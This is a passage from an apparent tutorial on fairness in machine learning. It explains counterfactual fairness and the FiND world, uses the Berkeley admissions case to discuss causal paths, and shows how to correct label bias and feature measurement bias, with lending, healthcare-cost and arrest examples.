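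The calculation for a woman without a stable job has three steps. In the first, abduction, the analyst infers her background from her data. Of the 300 such women, 250 are unqualified and 50 are qualified but met a prejudiced employer, so the probability that she is qualified is one in six. The second step, action, sets her sex to male. The third, prediction, runs the mechanisms again and gives a one in six probability that she would have a stable job as a man. A bank that lends to everyone with a stable job and no one else rejects her as a woman but might have accepted her as a man, so its rule is not counterfactually fair.

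Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor passes the test if it uses only variables that A does not influence, directly or indirectly. Few recorded features usually meet this condition, so their method estimates the background variables from the data and a causal model, then trains a predictor on those estimates.

A predictor can pass the test and still be poor. A bank that rejects everyone passes, for example. In the label bias case, where sex affects only the clerks' records, a model that uses job status alone is counterfactually fair, but it predicts 0.7 for everyone with a stable job instead of the true 0.8. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are practically equivalent, but Silva (2024) denies this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

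The answer also depends on assumptions that no data can test. The figure of one in six assumes that every woman with a stable job would also have one as a man. The job a person would get as a woman could instead be independent of the job the same person would get as a man. The file would look identical, with stable jobs for 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men, but a woman without a stable job would have had one as a man with probability one half rather than one sixth. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments on every variable, and they advise treating such a model as a provisional conjecture. The gap between the two probabilities illustrates Kasirzadeh and Smart's warning that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider.

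### Removing the effects and keeping the person

In *What Is Fairness?* (2022), Bothmann, Peters and Bischl imagine changing the world rather than the person. They start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. People differ in many ways, so someone has to decide which differences matter for the task. In lending, what matters is the probability of repaying. But a society may decide that sex must not count, and that individuals should not be held responsible for the effects of their sex. Two applicants who differ only in sex then count as equals even if their real chances of repaying differ.

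The relevant probability is therefore the one each applicant would have in a fictitious, normatively desired (FiND) world. Bothmann and colleagues define it as a world in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the target variable, either directly or through other features. The woman in the lending example is still a woman there, but employers no longer treat her differently.

| | Counterfactual world | FiND world |
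|---|---|---|
| The applicant | changes sex | stays the same sex |
| Prejudiced employers | still turn women away | treat both sexes alike |
| A woman without a stable job | has one with probability 1/6 | has one with probability 1/6 |
| A man with a stable job | loses it with probability 1/5 | keeps it |
| Data used to train the model | the actual data | an approximation of data from the FiND world |
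| Use of the imagined world | to test whether predictions change | as the world in which predictions should be accurate |

Bothmann and colleagues say that their approach satisfies counterfactual fairness in a certain sense. A person and their imagined twin in the other group have the same features in the FiND world, so a model trained there gives them the same prediction. But they regard this as only a necessary condition, because a fair decision also needs the right probability for each individual. They therefore reject the idea that fairness and predictive performance are opposed. They add that the rule linking features to outcomes may also differ in the FiND world. In the lending example the rule is assumed to stay the same, but a stable job might matter less for repayment in a society where women without one had other means of support.

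If sex has no effect on employment in that world, men and women have stable jobs at the same rate, but the definition doesn't determine what that rate is. If prejudiced employers currently leave posts empty, 250 women would have stable jobs without the prejudice. If they give the posts to men instead, the 450 jobs might be split evenly, with 225 for each group, and some men would be worse off than they are now. Bothmann and colleagues approximate the FiND world by adjusting the disadvantaged group's data to match the other group's, which corresponds to 250 women with stable jobs.

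### What a bank can check

The FiND world assigns a repayment probability to women without a stable job. Five in six would still lack one and one in six would have one, so the probability is

5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.47

The number is the same as in the measurement bias example, where a bank's proxy missed 50 of the 250 women with stable jobs. In both cases, the file records 300 women as having no stable job, and the unbiased prediction for them is 140 repayments.

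Under measurement bias, about 140 of these women will repay, because 50 really do have stable jobs. The bank can check this by lending to them and counting the repayments, or it can call their employers to find out which 50 have stable jobs. Under historical bias, about 120 will repay. The other 20 repayments would happen only in the FiND world, so no audit can find them. A bank that budgets for 140 repayments will lose money on the difference, even if it models the FiND world perfectly.

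Experiments with names on job applications provide some evidence about the FiND world, but they can't show which of the 300 women would have had a job, or whether a particular woman would then have repaid. Bothmann and colleagues accept that nobody has data from the FiND world, so the central condition for fair treatment in their theory is untestable, though an analyst can examine the causal model behind the approximation. Kusner and colleagues' comparison is also untestable, since nobody observes one person's life in both groups.

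### Fairness as accuracy in a fair world

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, put these ideas into a general framework. They assume a fair world with a distribution P over features, labels and groups, which nobody can access directly. A biasing process distorts P into P_D, the distribution that produces the dataset. The aim is to learn from the biased data a model that would be accurate under P, so fairness becomes accuracy in the fair world. The mathematics is the same whether that world is hidden or purely imaginary.

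Favier and colleagues contrast this with the more common practice of maximising accuracy on the available data subject to a fairness constraint, such as equal approval rates. Under that approach, making a model fairer usually makes it less accurate. They regard this trade-off as false because the analyst is measuring accuracy against labels they already believe are biased.

In their main experiment, Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students. A model that used everything, including race and sex, had a root mean squared error of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex but keeping test scores and earlier grades raised it to 0.894. A counterfactually fair model that inferred a hidden variable for each student's knowledge had an error of 0.929, and another that used only the parts of the scores that race and sex did not explain had an error of 0.918. Kusner and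 colleagues present this loss of accuracy as a trade-off for fairness. But they also believe that social factors bias the first-year grades themselves, and the errors are measured against those grades. The fair models could be more accurate in an unbiased world, although the experiment can't show whether they would be.

A constraint on the data can also fail to reproduce the fair world. Favier and colleagues give the example of an American healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. Giving both groups high scores equally often would not necessarily help, because the extra high scores might not go to the patients who are ill.

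To say more about a world nobody can see, Favier and colleagues consider two assumptions about it. One is statistical parity, which makes the label independent of the group:

Y ⟂ A

They illustrate the condition with a label for being a sports enthusiast. Men might prefer football and women volleyball, but the condition holds if equal shares of men and women are enthusiasts.

The other assumption is that the label is independent of the group among people with the same features:

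Y ⟂ A | X

Two job candidates with the same experience then have the same chance of being hired whatever their race, but one group may have more experience and so be hired at a higher rate overall. Intermediate versions of these two conditions compare only people who share some chosen features.

The lending datasets show how easily the two conditions come apart:

| | Recorded with a stable job | Repayment rate with one | Repayment rate without one | Overall repayment rate |
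|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 250 of 500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Women, measurement bias | 200 of 500 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| Women, historical bias | 200 of 500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

With measurement bias, the recorded data satisfy statistical parity but violate the condition that people with the same recorded features have the same outcomes. The historical bias data violate parity but satisfy this second condition, so an analyst who requires only the second will find nothing to correct, however many women employers turned away. The original lending world, in which the groups are identical, satisfies both conditions. Each assumption, together with a bias mechanism, restricts what the biased data can look like, so an analyst can partly check the assumption against those data.

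Favier and colleagues call the condition Y ⟂ A | X "We're All Equal". They take their general approach from Friedler and colleagues, who had already used the phrase for the assumption that the groups hardly differ in the qualities that matter, which is much closer to statistical parity. If women have lost jobs through discrimination, Friedler and colleagues' version supports equal lending rates, while Favier and colleagues' version accepts unequal ones. Because the phrase has both meanings, readers need the formula to tell which one is intended.

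### All effects or only the unfair ones

The FiND world removes every effect of the sensitive attribute. Many other researchers would remove only the effects that run along unfair paths. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas Carulla and colleagues draw this distinction using resolving variables, which the sensitive attribute influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path runs from the sensitive attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser also treat unfairness as an effect that may run along only some paths, and Kusner and colleagues allow for variants of their criterion that do the same.

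Chiappa and Isaac describe how to make a prediction on this basis. The analyst imagines the person in the other group, but changes the attribute only along the unfair paths. Features that the attribute doesn't influence, or influences only fairly, stay as they are. The analyst replaces any feature that carries unfair influence with a corrected version.

Both sides appeal to the law. Bothmann and colleagues argue that several laws forbid distinguishing between people because of a protected attribute. People who differ only in that attribute must therefore count as equal, which in their view means removing the attribute's later effects too. They say that removing only some causal paths doesn't reflect what many current laws require, though they grant that the law may change.

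In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) start from two doctrines in American and European law and reach a different conclusion. Disparate treatment concerns decisions that use the protected attribute itself, so avoiding it requires that the attribute have no direct effect. Disparate impact concerns neutral-looking rules that harm one group, and its strictest form would rule out any effect of the attribute, direct or indirect. But an employer may defend such a rule as a business necessity, for example because the job requires a certain skill. The law may therefore forbid only the direct effect, every effect, or something in between, depending on which causal paths a court accepts as necessary.

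In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the US Supreme Court ruled on a company that required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs, which fewer Black applicants had. The court found that the company had no business need for the requirement, so the path from race through education to employment counted against it. The company could have defended the same path if the jobs had required what a diploma certifies. It is therefore hard to use American disparate impact law to support a general rule of removing all effects of a protected attribute. Bothmann and colleagues' argument fits better with laws that forbid unequal treatment and have no exception for business need.

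### The Berkeley admissions under both views

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the 8,442 men and 35 percent of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study. The gap was wider in the six largest departments, which together admitted about 44 percent of men and 30 percent of women. Yet four of those six admitted women at a higher rate than men. The combined rate was lower for women because they applied less often to the two departments that were easiest to enter. Of the applications to these six departments, those two received about half of the men's and only 7 percent of the women's.

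The usual graph has an arrow from sex (A) to department (D), one from department to admission (Y) and one directly from sex to admission. To isolate the direct arrow, one can calculate what share of men would have been admitted if they had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as women. At each department's admission rate for men, about 30 percent would have got in, the same as the women's rate. On this calculation, the entire gap comes from the path through department choice. This assumes that nothing else influences both department choice and admission. The applicant's home state might influence both, a possibility that statisticians debated at the time.

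If department choice is a resolving variable, the admissions committees have nothing to correct, and the fair world, in Favier and colleagues' terms, satisfies Y ⟂ A | D. If every effect of sex must be removed, the whole gap must be eliminated, and the fair world satisfies Y ⟂ A.

Plečko and Bareinboim use a simplified model to show what this means for one applicant. Men apply to science departments with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5; otherwise they apply to the humanities. Science departments admit 80 percent of applicants and humanities departments 10 percent, regardless of sex. As a result, 59 percent of men and 45 percent of women get in, the same 14-point gap as in the six departments.

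Consider a woman who applied to the humanities. If her choice of department is acceptable, her chance of admission stays at 0.1, the same as that of a man who made the same choice. If the effect of sex on that choice must also go, the calculation has to allow for the possibility that she would otherwise have applied to science. In the model, each person has an inclination towards science that is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with low values meaning a stronger interest. Women apply to science if their value is below 0.5, and men if theirs is below 0.7. Her value is therefore somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and the chance that it is below 0.7 is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Her corrected chance of admission is

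0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38

Women who applied to science keep their chance of 0.8. The average for women rises to 0.59, which equals that of men.

Plečko and Bareinboim compare this model with another in which the university ignores departments and admits 24 percent of men and 10 percent of women. The gap is again 14 points, but direct discrimination now causes it, and both views require the university to raise women's chance of admission to 24 percent. Admission rates by department can show which model is right, since the overall gap is the same in both but only the second predicts a gap within each department.

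The corrected figure of 0.38 is awkward to use. A humanities department that acted on it would favour a woman over an equally qualified man because she might have preferred physics, even though admitting her would not let her study physics. Bothmann and colleagues could reply that the two applicants are not relevantly equal, because her sex had already narrowed her options. That may justify helping her, but it is a weak reason for this department to admit her.

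Accepting department choice as an explanation can hide unfairness. Women might avoid a department because of its off-putting advertising or its reputation for treating them badly. Chiappa and Isaac add that a college could lower admission rates in the departments women prefer, which would make the path unfair even if women chose those departments freely. The original Berkeley study largely cleared the admissions committees, but it blamed women's earlier upbringing and education for steering them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Chiappa and Isaac therefore suggest that the path can be fair when judging the college's responsibility but still unfair when judging society's.

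For a model that will help a university choose students, a sensible first step is to split the path between sex and department. If the analyst can measure whether applicants saw the off-putting advertisements, that exposure gets its own node on the path, and the university can correct for the part of the effect it caused. The rest comes from upbringing and schooling. Whether a university should make up for that depends on its duties, which cannot be determined from the admissions data.

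## Correcting label bias

In the lending example with label bias, women with stable jobs repay at a rate of 0.8, but the clerks' file shows 0.6. A model trained on that file can do a lot of harm. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) relabelled a growing share of the disadvantaged group's favourable cases as unfavourable before training. This harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data, and even weak label bias had a sizeable effect. To correct the bias, an analyst has to infer actual repayment from the clerks' records.

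### From recorded rates to true rates

The bias mechanism is the table of probabilities P(Ỹ | Y, A). With two groups and a label that has two values, Adriaensen and colleagues need only four numbers to describe it, two for each group. One is the share of favourable outcomes that the clerks miss, and the other is the share of unfavourable outcomes that they record as favourable:

m = P(Ỹ=0 | Y=1, A=a)

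f = P(Ỹ=1 | Y=0, A=a)

Take people in one group who have the same features x, and write p for their true probability of repaying. The file can show a repayment for two reasons. Either the borrower repaid and the clerk recorded it, which has probability (1 − m)p, or the borrower defaulted and the clerk recorded a repayment anyway, which has probability f(1 − p). Adding the two gives

P(Ỹ=1 | x, a) = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

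So the recorded probability is a linear function of the true one, as Favier and colleagues prove. This assumes that the clerks' error rates depend only on the true outcome and the group, and not on the borrower's other features. Solving for p gives the correction. Subtract the false positive recording rate, then divide by one minus both error rates:

p = (P(Ỹ=1 | x, a) − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the lending example, the clerks record a quarter of women's repayments as defaults and make no other mistakes, so m = 0.25 and f = 0 for women. Dividing the recorded rates of 0.6 and 0.3 by 0.75 gives the true rates, 0.8 and 0.4. If the clerks also recorded a tenth of women's defaults as repayments, the recorded rates would be 0.62 and 0.36. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.65 would again give the true rates.

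The division also magnifies any chance error in the recorded rates. Dividing by 0.75 enlarges an error by only a third, but if m and f add up to 0.8, the divisor is 0.2 and an error of 0.02 becomes 0.1. If they add up to 1, the clerks are as likely to write "repaid" for a defaulter as for a repayer, and no formula can recover the true rates from the records.

### A different threshold for each group

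Suppose the bank lends when the true probability of repayment is above 0.65. By the linear relation, a woman's true probability is above 0.65 exactly when her recorded probability is above 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.49. The bank could therefore leave its model uncorrected and use a threshold of 0.49 for women and 0.65 for men. Favier and colleagues point out that separate thresholds can replace the correction in general, because the correction never changes the order of people within a group.

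The correction therefore can't help the bank decide which women are better borrowers. It does change how women compare with men, and it matters whenever the bank uses the probability itself, for example to set an interest rate or budget for losses.

A bank that doesn't want to use sex in loan decisions can still use it to correct the training data. After the correction, men and women with the same job status have the same repayment rate, so a model trained on the corrected rates needs only job status as an input.

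### Finding the error rates

The recorded data limit the error rates but don't determine them. As long as the record is right more often than chance, the share of repayments that clerks record correctly (1 − m) can't be lower than the highest recorded repayment rate in the group, and f can't be higher than the lowest. For women, m could therefore be as high as 0.4 and f as high as 0.3. An analyst who guessed m = 0.4 and f = 0 would conclude that every woman with a stable job repays and that half of those without one do.

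An assumption about the unbiased world can narrow this down. If men's records are correct, no clerk records a default as a repayment, and women truly repay as often as men, then women's overall recorded rate of 0.45 must be 0.6 × (1 − m), which gives m = 0.25. (Enforcing demographic parity relies on a similar assumption.) But if women actually repay less often because the bank charges them more interest, the same calculation will count some real defaults as repayments.

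Fairness metrics may fail to reveal label bias. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, used data on about 130,000 Americans, each scored on how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services. They treated the score as the truth and created biased labels by requiring a score of 0.3 from white people and 0.7 from Black people for a positive label. When they first made the groups' true rates equal, the data without added bias came out as the least biased on all six metrics. When they kept the original rates, which differed widely, most of the metrics hardly changed after they added the label bias.

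So the bank usually has to check a random sample of each group's loans, not just the recorded defaults, against the original statements. The formula uses the share of repayments that the clerks misrecorded as defaults. Of the 500 women, 300 repaid, and the clerks recorded 75 of those as defaulters, so the share is 25 percent. An audit of the 275 recorded defaults would instead find that 75 of them, or 27 percent, are wrong. The two figures are close here by coincidence; among women with stable jobs, half of the recorded defaults are wrong.

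Adriaensen and colleagues likewise take the rates from domain knowledge or from a small set of cases with both the biased and the true label. They advise against learning the rates together with the classifier, because several combinations of rates and classifier can then fit the data equally well.

### When errors depend on more than the group

The correction can go wrong even if the bank knows the group's overall error rate exactly. Suppose the clerks are suspicious of women without steady work. They misrecord one in eight repayments by women with stable jobs and half of those by women without one. That is 25 of 200 and 50 of 100, so they still misrecord a quarter of women's repayments overall. The results look like this:

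| | True rate | Recorded rate | Rate after dividing by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a stable job | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Women without a stable job | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| All women | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

The total is right, so checking the overall rate would not reveal the error. But the corrected rate for women with stable jobs is further from the truth than the recorded rate, and women without stable jobs still look much riskier than they are. The bank needs a separate error rate for each job status, and if it has to split the data by many features, it soon runs out of audited loans.

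*GFLC* (2025) proposes a method for correcting label errors that depend on a person's features as well as on the true label. It also cites earlier evidence that label errors can make some fairness methods more biased than methods that ignore fairness.

Some errors don't fit the four-number table. In image segmentation, people mark which parts of an image belong to an object, and they may systematically distort the outline for one group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) proposes ways to measure the direction of these distortions. It notes that existing remedies need either true labels or a known bias, but that label bias mostly occurs where true labels are expensive or impossible to get.

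### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

A label can also accurately record the wrong thing. The best-documented case is an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes, data that are rarely available for a commercial product.

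Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. It used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. Patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

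The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

Yet the algorithm was well calibrated for cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The problem was the link between health and cost, since Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. In the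 graph, need and race both have arrows into cost, so cost is a biased label for need.

A simulation of the bias's effect on the programme replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. In practice, doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, whereas 18.3 percent would have been if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

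They then trained three new algorithms in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

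The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group, even though all three labels sound reasonable and each algorithm also predicted the other two outcomes fairly well.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, without any other change to the algorithm.

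This is strong evidence that a better label can do more than an elaborate correction. The 84 percent figure somewhat overstates the improvement, though, because it measures bias by chronic conditions, and the new label was partly a prediction of health. Chronic conditions are also recorded only if someone diagnoses them. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits per year than white patients (4.31 against 4.94), so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses.

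### Using several imperfect outcomes at once

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, object that replacing one stand-in with another doesn't guarantee fairness on any other aspect of health. They suggest treating health as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly, and using several imperfect measures of it together. Their graph has arrows from the patient's earlier features to health and from health to eight indicators: total cost, avoidable cost, the number of chronic conditions and five clinical measurements. In a simple version, each indicator follows the equation

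indicator = (weight × health) + (shift × A) + error

The weight describes how strongly the indicator reflects health. The shift allows the indicator to differ between groups even when health is the same, which is label bias. Because poor health affects all eight indicators, the model can estimate health from what they have in common. This only works if the indicators are unrelated among patients in the same group with the same health.

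They applied this to the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. First they built a cost-based score that closely resembled the commercial one, with a rank correlation of 0.82. They then adjusted the score for race by including race when they fitted the model and giving everyone the same value for race when they made predictions. This only slightly reduced the difference in chronic conditions between Black and white patients with the same score. A score for latent health, with the same adjustment, largely removed the difference.

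When they added a shift for cost, they estimated that white patients cost 21.9 percent more than equally healthy Black patients. (The caption of their table of shifts gives the opposite direction, but the text agrees with the earlier finding that Black patients cost less.) The number of chronic conditions also had a strong shift by race, which is a reason to be cautious about using it as a replacement label. Avoidable costs had a weak shift. But allowing for the shifts did not make the risk scores fairer.

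The result is encouraging, but the test is partly circular, because the number of chronic conditions is one of the indicators that define latent health. The model also assumes linear relationships and would have trouble correcting a bias that the indicators share. A patient who rarely sees a doctor will have low costs and few diagnoses, and the model may treat both as signs of good health. Blood tests help only if the patient has had them. The indicators should therefore come from sources that are likely to fail in different ways.

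### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Label bias is harder to correct in the tools that courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, such as COMPAS. No one has a reliable record of who offends, so these tools learn from arrests instead. A study of drug dealing in Seattle found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did.

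Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, found that for assault and robbery, arrest was generally more likely when the offender was white, so arrest data do not always overstate offending by Black people relative to white people. One explanation they consider is that the police put fewer resources into solving less serious violent crimes with Black victims. Arrest rates also varied greatly between places and types of offence, and the estimated effect of race changed in size and direction depending on which crimes were sampled. They warn that tools trained on arrests can severely underestimate reoffending in some groups, such as sex offenders.

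A single pair of error rates for each race would therefore be a poor correction, because it might raise estimates that should fall. For example, an analyst who set the rates from research on drug arrests could adjust robbery estimates in the wrong direction.

### Leaving out a feature

Even without knowing any error rates, an analyst can sometimes improve a model trained on a biased label by leaving out a feature. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that the analyst should do so if, among people with the same values of the other features, the feature's correlations with the recorded label and with the true outcome have opposite signs. In the linear case, they prove that leaving the feature out reduces the squared error on the true outcome, and that the same holds if its correlation with the true outcome is zero.

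The lending example is a case with zero correlation. Among people with the same job status, sex is related to recorded repayment but not to true repayment. For applicants with stable jobs, dropping sex changes the predictions from 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women to 0.7 for everyone, which halves the average squared error in these probabilities from 0.02 to 0.01. Correcting with the right error rates reduces it to zero.

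Their main example concerns neighbourhoods. Let Z be the level of policing where a person lives, Y₀ and Y₁ the person's offending in an earlier and a later period, and Ỹ₀ and Ỹ₁ the arrests in those periods. Policing and offending both affect arrests:

Y₀ → Ỹ₀ ← Z → Ỹ₁ ← Y₁

Earlier and later offending are also correlated, and there may be an arrow from Z to offending. The model predicts later arrests from earlier ones, and the question is whether it should also use the neighbourhood.

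If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed area, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police. That person will probably also offend less in future, but be arrested more often. Using the neighbourhood as a predictor therefore improves the prediction of arrests but moves the prediction of offending in the wrong direction. Past arrests are a collider, so the mechanism is the same as with the music students' first test scores.

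In the mathematical version, every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let α be the effect of policing on arrests, β its effect on offending, γ the effect of offending on arrests, and δ the covariance between the unexplained parts of offending in the two periods. If β is zero, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that, among people with the same past arrests,

Cov(Z, Y₁ | Ỹ₀) = −αγδ

With their values of 0.4 for each of these three parameters, policing in the model has a covariance of −0.064 with later offending and about +0.31 with later arrests.

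Opposite signs are sufficient but not necessary for leaving out the neighbourhood to help. The theorem implies that, in a linear model like this one, leaving it out reduces squared error whenever its conditional covariance with offending is less than half its covariance with arrests. With the same parameter values, the signs are opposite only while β is below about 0.09, but the simpler model remains better until β reaches about 0.38. If the label is correct, the two covariances are equal and leaving out a feature never helps in this way. The advice therefore doesn't apply to measurement bias, where a model must use the sensitive attribute to adjust for the distorted feature.

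The analyst can calculate a feature's correlation with arrests but has to assume its correlation with offending. In data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since they couldn't observe offending, they simulated it, varying its assumed relationship with arrest in a heavily policed district. The simpler model predicted simulated offending better when that relationship was negative, and the larger one did when it was sufficiently positive. A court choosing between the models would therefore have to debate which relationship to assume.

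Their second test used a synthetic version of the healthcare data, which includes a more direct measure of need. They trained two models to predict costs, one on 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Past costs probably reflect who has easy access to care, which helps to predict spending more than it helps to predict illness.

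### Which remedy to try first

The best first step is to choose a label close to the real goal, because this requires no error rates and no assumption that the errors are the same for everyone. A bank could use dates and amounts from its payment system instead of the clerks' verdicts. This approach fails when no better label exists or when the new label depends on the same unequal treatment as the old one, as diagnoses may.

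If true labels are too expensive to collect for everyone, the next option is to collect them for a random sample. Even a sample too small to train a model can show which features to leave out and whether error rates vary with job status or type of offence. The people who check the sample must not share the original bias. If the bank asks the clerks to review their own decisions, they may simply confirm them.

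Checking a sample works well for labels written by a language model, such as diagnoses extracted from medical reports, because the original text is still available. Someone who knows the language of the reports can count the errors in each group. An analyst can also rerun the model on the same report with only the patient's sex changed, to see whether sex affects the label directly. Using a second language model to check the labels is riskier, since it may make the same mistakes.

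Correcting with error rates from elsewhere is the last resort. It takes little effort, but rates from another bank or an earlier year may not apply, and they are rarely broken down by the features that matter. For arrests, even this may be impossible, because unreported crimes leave no file to audit. An analyst can then try a range of plausible error rates and see whether the decision changes. With the bank's threshold of 0.65 and a recorded repayment rate of 0.6 for women with stable jobs, the bank should lend to them if the clerks miss more than about 8 percent of repayments, assuming they make no other errors, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is 15 percent or 25.

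## Correcting measurement bias in the features

A bank that judges job stability by "days worked in the past three years" underestimates it for women who took maternity leave. In the graph for measurement bias, A → X̃ ← X → Y, only the recorded feature X̃ is distorted. The bank's repayment records are correct, so the analyst has to correct the feature rather than the label.

### From the recorded feature to the true one

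Let the proxy miss 40 percent of women's stable jobs, twice the share in the earlier version of this example, and make no other mistakes. Of the 500 women, 250 have a stable job but only 150 appear to, which is 30 percent of the group. The other 350 are a mixture of 250 women who have no stable job and 100 who do. Bayes' rule gives the probability that one of them has a stable job:

P(X=1 | X̃=0, A=1) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286

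Her probability of repaying is therefore

0.286 × 0.8 + 0.714 × 0.4 = 0.514

A man with the same file entry repays with probability 0.4, so a bank that applied the men's rate to women would underestimate their probability of repayment by 11 percentage points.

To correct measurement bias in the features, the analyst has to infer the true features from the recorded ones, P(X | X̃, A), because the model receives the distorted record as its input. The correction for label bias runs in the opposite direction, since the model predicts the true outcome and the analyst only has to know how clerks would record it, P(Ỹ | Y, A). Adriaensen and colleagues specify feature bias as P(X | X̃, A). They run the classifier on each possible version of the true features and average the predictions, weighted by how probable each version is given the record.

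The probability that a woman without a recorded stable job actually has one depends on how common stable jobs are. At a branch where 80 percent of women have one, the same proxy with the same 40 percent miss rate gives a probability of 0.32/0.52, or 0.615, and a repayment probability of 0.646. A bank that reused the figure of 0.286 from its first branch would get this wrong. It should reuse the miss rate instead and redo the calculation with the true share of women at the new branch who have stable jobs, which it can find by dividing the recorded share by one minus the miss rate (0.3/0.6 = 0.5 at the first branch).

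After the correction, women's predictions average 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.514 = 0.6, which is their true repayment rate. But no formula can identify which 100 of the 350 women have stable jobs, because their entries are the same as those of the other 250. If the bank lends above 0.65, it rejects all 350 with or without the correction, and it approves only 120 of the 300 women who would repay, compared with 200 of the 300 men. If it lends above 0.5, it approves all 500 women, including 250 without a stable job, but rejects every man without one. At both thresholds, the corrected predictions are calibrated but equalized odds fails.

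### A shifted record and a noisier one

Adriaensen and colleagues note that a proxy may be less favourable for the disadvantaged group or merely noisier. A less favourable proxy is off by the same amount for everyone in the group, while a noisier one has larger random errors, which cancel out on average.

To see the difference, suppose the bank uses a job stability score. True scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the men's recorded scores are exact. The women's scores are either five points too low or subject to random errors with a standard deviation of 10:

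| | Mean of recorded scores | Standard deviation | Recorded above 60 | Above 60 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 10 | 16% | 16% |
| Women, shifted record | 45 | 10 | 7% | 16% |
| Women, noisier record | 50 | 14 | 24% | 8% |

An analyst who knows the size of the shift can add five points to every woman's score without losing any information. Noise is harder to correct. If half the variance in the women's recorded scores is error, the best estimate of a woman's true score is halfway between her recorded score and the women's mean. With a mean of 50, a woman with a recorded score of 70 gets an estimate of 60, while a man with the same recorded score keeps his 70.

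These estimates are right on average but cluster around 50. A bank that requires a score of 60 will accept half as many women as men, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. A bank that requires only 40 will accept 92 percent of women and 84 percent of men. Using the raw scores doesn't solve the problem, because many of the women recorded above 60 scored that high only because of measurement error and will repay less often than men with the same score.

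The proxy that misses 40 percent of stable jobs lowers the average for women, which the analyst can correct. But it also records some women with stable jobs as having none, and the analyst can't tell them apart from the women who actually have none.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Pulse oximeters are a well-documented source of measurement bias in medicine. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from how much light the tissue absorbs. The true saturation is X, the reading is X̃, and the patient's need for treatment depends on X. In an experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigmented skin makes red-light absorption less sensitive to changes in oxygen, which supports the arrow from skin pigmentation to X̃.

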